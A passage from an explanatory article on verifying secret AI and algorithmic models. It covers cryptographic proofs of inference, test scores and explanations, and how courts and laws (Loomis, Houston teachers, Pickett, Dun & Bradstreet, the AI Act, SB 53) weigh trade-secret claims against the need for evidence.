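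The method cut the time needed to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. But it catches only models that behave substantially differently from the promised one, and nobody has proved that a clever provider can't forge a path that passes. Several natural attempts at forgery failed in tests on Llama-2-7B. The method also reveals some of the network's internal values, so a closed model would need extra protection.

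*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) instead adapts techniques that let a server compute on data it can't read. For a single pass of Llama-2-7B, one of its protocols was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof, but its guarantees are again weaker.

Song wants spot checks that work for closed models as providers run them, with rounded decimals, hidden instructions and hidden reasoning. In *FlashProve-Next*, the provider commits to all of these and proves a random sample of the steps. Each check allows for the rounding error of a single operation, so small errors don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, the checks rejected none of about 3.8 million honest pieces of work.

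This design needs far more than 20 checks, because the provider generates the random questions itself by hashing. If the questions happen to expose its cheating, it can change some trivial detail and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the overall chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Against a provider that falsifies half of the work, this requires

2⁶⁴ × 0.5ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰

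so k must be at least 104. The design uses 105 checks in each of three groups, or 315 in total. To give the same assurance against falsifying a tenth of the work, it would need 691 in each group, and the proof would cost about 6.6 times as much. If someone else supplies the random numbers, fewer checks are enough.

By default, the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that falsifies slightly less than half of the work. Song chose this threshold because the common ways of saving money affect more than half of it. For instance, sending a request to a cheaper model makes almost every step wrong.

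The largest complete proofs so far are for small models. One for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, took a graphics processor 450 seconds to generate. Song also says it is an open problem to prove fully that the fastest version hides everything it should.

### Proofs of test scores

The owner of a secret model can use the same tools to prove how well the model did on a test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe how in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The owner commits to the weights, runs the model on a published set of questions and proves each answer. Anyone can then confirm that the committed model got, say, 870 out of 1,000 right. A customer who later receives an answer with a proof that refers to the same commitment knows that it came from the model with that score. South and colleagues demonstrated this on several kinds of fairly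 small model.

FlashProve suggests that such proofs could soon be practical for large models. A test of 1,000 questions with up to 1,024 tokens each contains at most about a million tokens, and generating the proof would take one H100 about two and a half hours. Multiple-choice questions suit this method particularly well because each answer can be a single token.

The score can be real but misleading if the owner trained the model on the questions. To prevent this, the owner can publish the commitment before an auditor writes the questions, so the model can't have been trained on them. Xia and colleagues describe such a system, zkLLMPoT, which proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the parts of the calculation that zkLLMPoT covers took 131 seconds for one 512-token text.

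An owner could also run its model on twenty published tests and prove only the best result. As with the visa lottery, the remedy is to make the owner commit beforehand, in this case to the tests it will report.

### Proofs of explanations

A bank that refuses a loan could invent its explanation, or run an explanation program many times and keep the most convenient result. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) designed *ExpProof* to prevent this. It uses LIME, a common feature-attribution method that fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for many randomly altered versions of the application. The size of each term in the formula indicates how much one detail mattered for applications similar to this one.

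With *ExpProof*, the bank commits to its model and proves that it followed this procedure correctly, without revealing the model. The proof also covers the random changes, so the bank can't pick the ones it likes. In tests on small neural networks and random forests, a proof took a minute or two to make and less than a second to check.

The applicant can then be sure that the explanation came from the bank's committed model. But LIME's formula only approximates the model, so its explanation may not be faithful even when the bank calculates it honestly. The proof also doesn't show which method the bank should have used. In the earlier loan example, the bank could have made a valid proof for the explanation that gave the applicant's debt as the reason or for the one that gave her income. To prevent the bank from choosing between them, a regulator would have to fix the method and its settings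 before the bank sees the application.

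## Trade secret law and the duty to give evidence

The owner of a secret model can offer proofs about it, but usually has no reason to unless a law, a court or a customer demands evidence. Owners often respond to such demands by saying that the software is a trade secret. Courts have disagreed about how far this claim excuses an owner from providing the evidence.

### What trade secret law protects

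In the European Union, information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Texas Attorney General quotes an older American definition, which covers any formula, device or compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who don't have it. Source code, training data and a model's weights can qualify.

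The owner of a trade secret can sue somewho steals it or breaks a promise to keep it, but not someone who discovers it independently. Protection requires no registration and has no time limit, but it ends once the information becomes public. To get a patent, by contrast, an inventor must publish how the invention works, and in return can stop everyone else from using it for about 20 years.

AI developers often prefer secrecy to patents, partly because patents don't suit their products well. Tschider (2021), in *Beyond the “Black Box”*, points to limits on what inventors can patent and to the difficulty of enforcing AI patents. American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, and they have rejected many software patents on that ground. Patent holders would also struggle to show that a competitor was using their method on its own servers. Secrecy takes little effort when even the developers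 can't easily explain how the model reaches its decisions. A company can also use both, as Cybergenetics did when it patented its software for interpreting DNA samples but kept the source code secret.

A company can share a trade secret with employees and suppliers who promise confidentiality and still keep its legal protection. Trade secret law doesn't entitle the company to hide the secret from everyone. To withhold relevant evidence from a court, the company needs a separate rule, called a privilege. New Jersey has one, but judges there can refuse to apply it if it would tend to hide fraud or cause some other injustice.

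### Risk scores in sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge received a report from COMPAS, the secret commercial score discussed earlier, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

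Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. The developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighed the answers or turned them into scores. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could check the answers and use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. But he could not check the calculation itself, and checking the answers would not have revealed an error in it, such as counting his arrests twice.

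Secrecy also hampered the court. Loomis argued that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the software assessed men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account, and the court approved the use of gender without settling the question. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers, but they had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

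The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They can't use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely remain in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must carry written warnings, including that the developer keeps the weighting secret, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing, which its developer had also said, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

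These safeguards are weaker than they look. A judge who reads that the weighting is secret still doesn't know whether a particular score is too high or too low. If other reasons must be enough to justify the sentence, the score either makes no difference or makes one that the defendant can't check. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin* in 2017, so the ruling stood.

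### Teachers' scores that nobody could recompute

From 2011 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the progress of each teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the resulting score to sort teachers into five groups, the lowest being those below −2.

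A small error could change a teacher's rating. Suppose a teacher's students fall 4 points short of the average. If the standard error is 2.01, the teacher's score is −4/2.01, or −1.99, which is in the second-lowest group. If the standard error is 1.99, the score is −2.01, which is in the lowest group. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS refused to show its source code to the teachers or even to the district, which never checked the scores. An expert for the teachers couldn't reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Each score also depended on the test results of other teachers' students. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might change their colleagues' scores.

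The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers should have had the chance to run their own tests. The Houston court saw the same unfairness in a score that no teacher could recalculate, and it refused to dismiss the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure.

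The district argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The court agreed, but said the district couldn't use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. If a public agency can't give people a fair procedure while using a secret algorithm, it has to stop using the algorithm for that purpose, and the company can keep its secret.

The court rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. It held that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The teachers had a strong claim to verification, meaning a check that SAS had followed its own formula correctly, but not to proof that the formula measured good teaching.

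The case ended in a settlement. The American Federation of Teachers reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores while the teachers had no way to independently test or challenge them.

### The source code of DNA software

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and found two guns and a ski mask along their escape routes. Conventional DNA analysis connected Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns weren't good enough for that method. Prosecutors turned to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele identified him as a source of DNA on one of the guns.

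The program TrueAllele estimates how much better a suspect's DNA explains a sample than a stranger's would. The estimate depends on many assumptions about how DNA samples mix and decay, so nobody can confirm it from the sample alone. New Jersey courts had never accepted evidence from TrueAllele, and a judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the program. The defence asked for the program's source code and the records of its design, testing and known bugs.

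Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics, objected that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code. At ten lines an hour, reading them would take 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half working years. But an expert can also run the program and concentrate on the parts most likely to contain mistakes. That is why the conditions of inspection mattered so much:

| | Company's first offer | Defence's proposal |
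|---|---|---|
| Notes | By hand, and returned to the company | Notes and screenshots of relevant code |
| Working conditions | Company's computer, with a supervisor and cameras | Company's computer, with any software the expert needs |
| Penalty for a leak | Automatic $1 million fine and full liability | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Experts who work for competitors | Excluded | Excluded |

The company later let the expert keep the notes but insisted on most of its other conditions. Both sides accepted that the code should stay confidential. They disagreed about whether the expert could review it properly under the company's conditions.

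The trial judge sided with the prosecution, but the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). When prosecutors rely on new software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need for the code and related documents can see them under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Judges consider whether the request has a rational basis, including what experts say; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything else relevant to the case.

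The prosecution had relied on more than thirty validation studies and publications. The court was unconvinced, because Perlin or his colleagues had taken part in most of the studies and none had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The court also had the example of FST, a program New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. Validation studies had supported FST, but experts who read its code found that it sometimes left part of the DNA data out of the calculation without any notice to the user. According to the court, this overstated the likelihood of guilt.

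The court's other main example, coding errors in TrueAllele's competitor STRmix, is weaker because the court acknowledged that testing had revealed the errors before anyone read the code. The errors show that DNA software can be wrong, but not that only a code review would reveal it. STRmix (2021) also complained that some of the briefs in the case contained false information about its software.

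The case went back to the trial judge for the review. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that within two weeks prosecutors asked the appeal court to reconsider, arguing that the court had relied on incorrect information.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more.

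An Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although it had given CK nothing further. She went to court again. The judges noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal rated her unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert said that she needed the formula, the value it gave to each fact about her, and a list of other people's scores so that she could check whether the company had treated her the same way.

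The judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The explanation has to be short and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a full description of every step is enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how far different information about them would have changed the result.

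Austrian law normally denied a person's request for access to information if granting it would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims a secret must now show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

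The ruling makes it much harder for a company to refuse an explanation by claiming secrecy. But Bordt and colleagues found that many different explanations can fit the same decision, so a company can easily choose a short one selectively. Without access to the scoring system, CK couldn't confirm any of them and would depend on the regulator or the court to compare the explanation with the real calculation.

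### The AI Act, SB 53 and trade agreements

The EU's AI Act also gives regulators more access than it gives the public. For high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applicants or select job candidates, national authorities can demand documentation and the training and testing data. They can ask for source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. Officials must keep any trade secrets they see confidential.

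Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like credit scoring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Whether an authority can already use its powers against a particular system depends on the final form of that change. The duties for general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including to source code.

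California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish certain safety documents, but lets them redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This lets an investigator compare the two versions after an accident. But the law doesn't provide for routine checks of the redactions, so readers have to trust the developer's description of what is missing.

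The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from requiring access to a foreign company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling or using the software in its country. The EU's agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom have similar clauses.

A law that made every foreign developer hand over its code before selling a product could therefore breach the North American agreement. But the agreement lets regulators and courts obtain code for a specific investigation or case if they protect it from leaks. An order like the one in Pickett's case would fit this exception. It is less clear whether the clause restricting demands for code covers a model's weights, which are neither source code nor a written sequence of steps. The United States stopped supporting a similar clause in World Trade Organization talks in 2023, to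 leave more room for regulating technology companies.

### Should owners have to disclose their code?

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a system is fair. Most people can't read code, and experts often struggle to predict what it will do. With machine learning, the code may show how the system learned but not the rule it learned. They would rather have designers build in evidence of fairness from the start, as in their visa lottery example.

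This argument is persuasive for new systems. But Pickett and the Houston teachers faced software whose makers had built in no such evidence, and nobody could add it to decisions already made. They had to either inspect the system or trust the vendor. Because disclosing code is insufficient, there is also reason to ask for more, such as the weights, the test records and a copy of the system to run. Code alone can still sometimes reveal a serious fault, as it did with the New York program.

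In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. She points out that judges can already reject irrelevant requests and impose protective orders, so a privilege mostly helps companies withhold relevant evidence. She also argues that the privilege implies defendants are more likely to steal secrets than business rivals are, since rivals routinely see each other's secrets in civil lawsuits.

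Companies reply that each expert who sees the code adds a risk of leaks, and that a vendor might stop working with the police if it had to disclose its code in every case. Losing access to such programs could also hurt defendants. TrueAllele found no match between Pickett's co-defendant and any of the samples, and other defendants have used the program to argue for their innocence.

The New Jersey court took a middle course by letting defendants overcome the privilege if they show a particular need. In practice, that favours defendants with good experts. Pickett's expert had reviewed two similar programs and wrote a 24-page declaration. A defendant without such help may be unable to say what is wrong with code he has never seen. Wexler's rule would reduce this problem, but a defendant would still need an expert to make use of the code.

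Developers also object that disclosure would destroy the value of their work. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for his code. That is a good argument against publishing the code, but a much weaker one against showing it to one expert who is barred from working for competitors.

The other objection is that people who know the rules will game the system. Kroll and colleagues accept this objection for tax audits and airport security. If a tax office audited everyone who claimed more than $10,000 in travel costs, cheats would claim $9,999. But Loomis couldn't change how often police had arrested him, and Pickett couldn't change his DNA. Credit scores fall in between. An applicant who learns that late payments count against her may start paying on time, which is what the lender wants. If the score also rewarded owning an expensive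 phone, she could raise it by borrowing one, without becoming more likely to repay the loan.

Secrecy is most useful where people can easily change the things a system measures without changing what it is meant to detect. Security is a separate reason for secrecy, since a published description of a chatbot's defences could help attackers.

### Protective orders, confidential review and refusing to buy

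A protective order gives access to the person with the strongest reason to look for mistakes. Courts can also enforce it. Criminal Legal News reports that the New Jersey judges wanted the order to have "teeth" and listed suspending professional licences and prosecution for contempt among the possible penalties. But the method is slow and expensive and usually requires a lawsuit. If the findings stay sealed, the next defendant may have to pay another expert to find the same fault.

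A regulator can examine a system once on behalf of everyone it affects, and can compare thousands of decisions without showing one person's data to another. Tschider similarly proposes that developers deposit details of their training, processes and systems for third parties to review. She thinks this would reveal more about safety and fairness than an explanation of the algorithm would.

The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the reviewer. Vienna's city council accepted an explanation that a court later had good reason to doubt, and CK learned this only by going back to court. Germany's constitutional court refused to let official approval of voting machines replace a check by voters. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for trust by showing that the model the regulator examined is the one making the decisions.

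A public body can also refuse to buy software that the people it affects can't check, or at least refuse to use it for decisions about them. This was the Houston court's solution, and it exposes no secrets. The North American trade agreement wouldn't prevent this, because its rules on source code don't apply to government purchases. An agency can also negotiate access before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its prison service in 2012 and could have asked then for the right to show defendants how the score works.

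Refusing to buy software can't help people whom the software has already harmed, or CK, who had no say in which credit agency her phone company used. It can also do harm if the rejected software is better than what replaces it. If Houston's scores had been accurate, dropping them could have left some children with worse teachers. The district had no good way of knowing, because it had never checked the scores.
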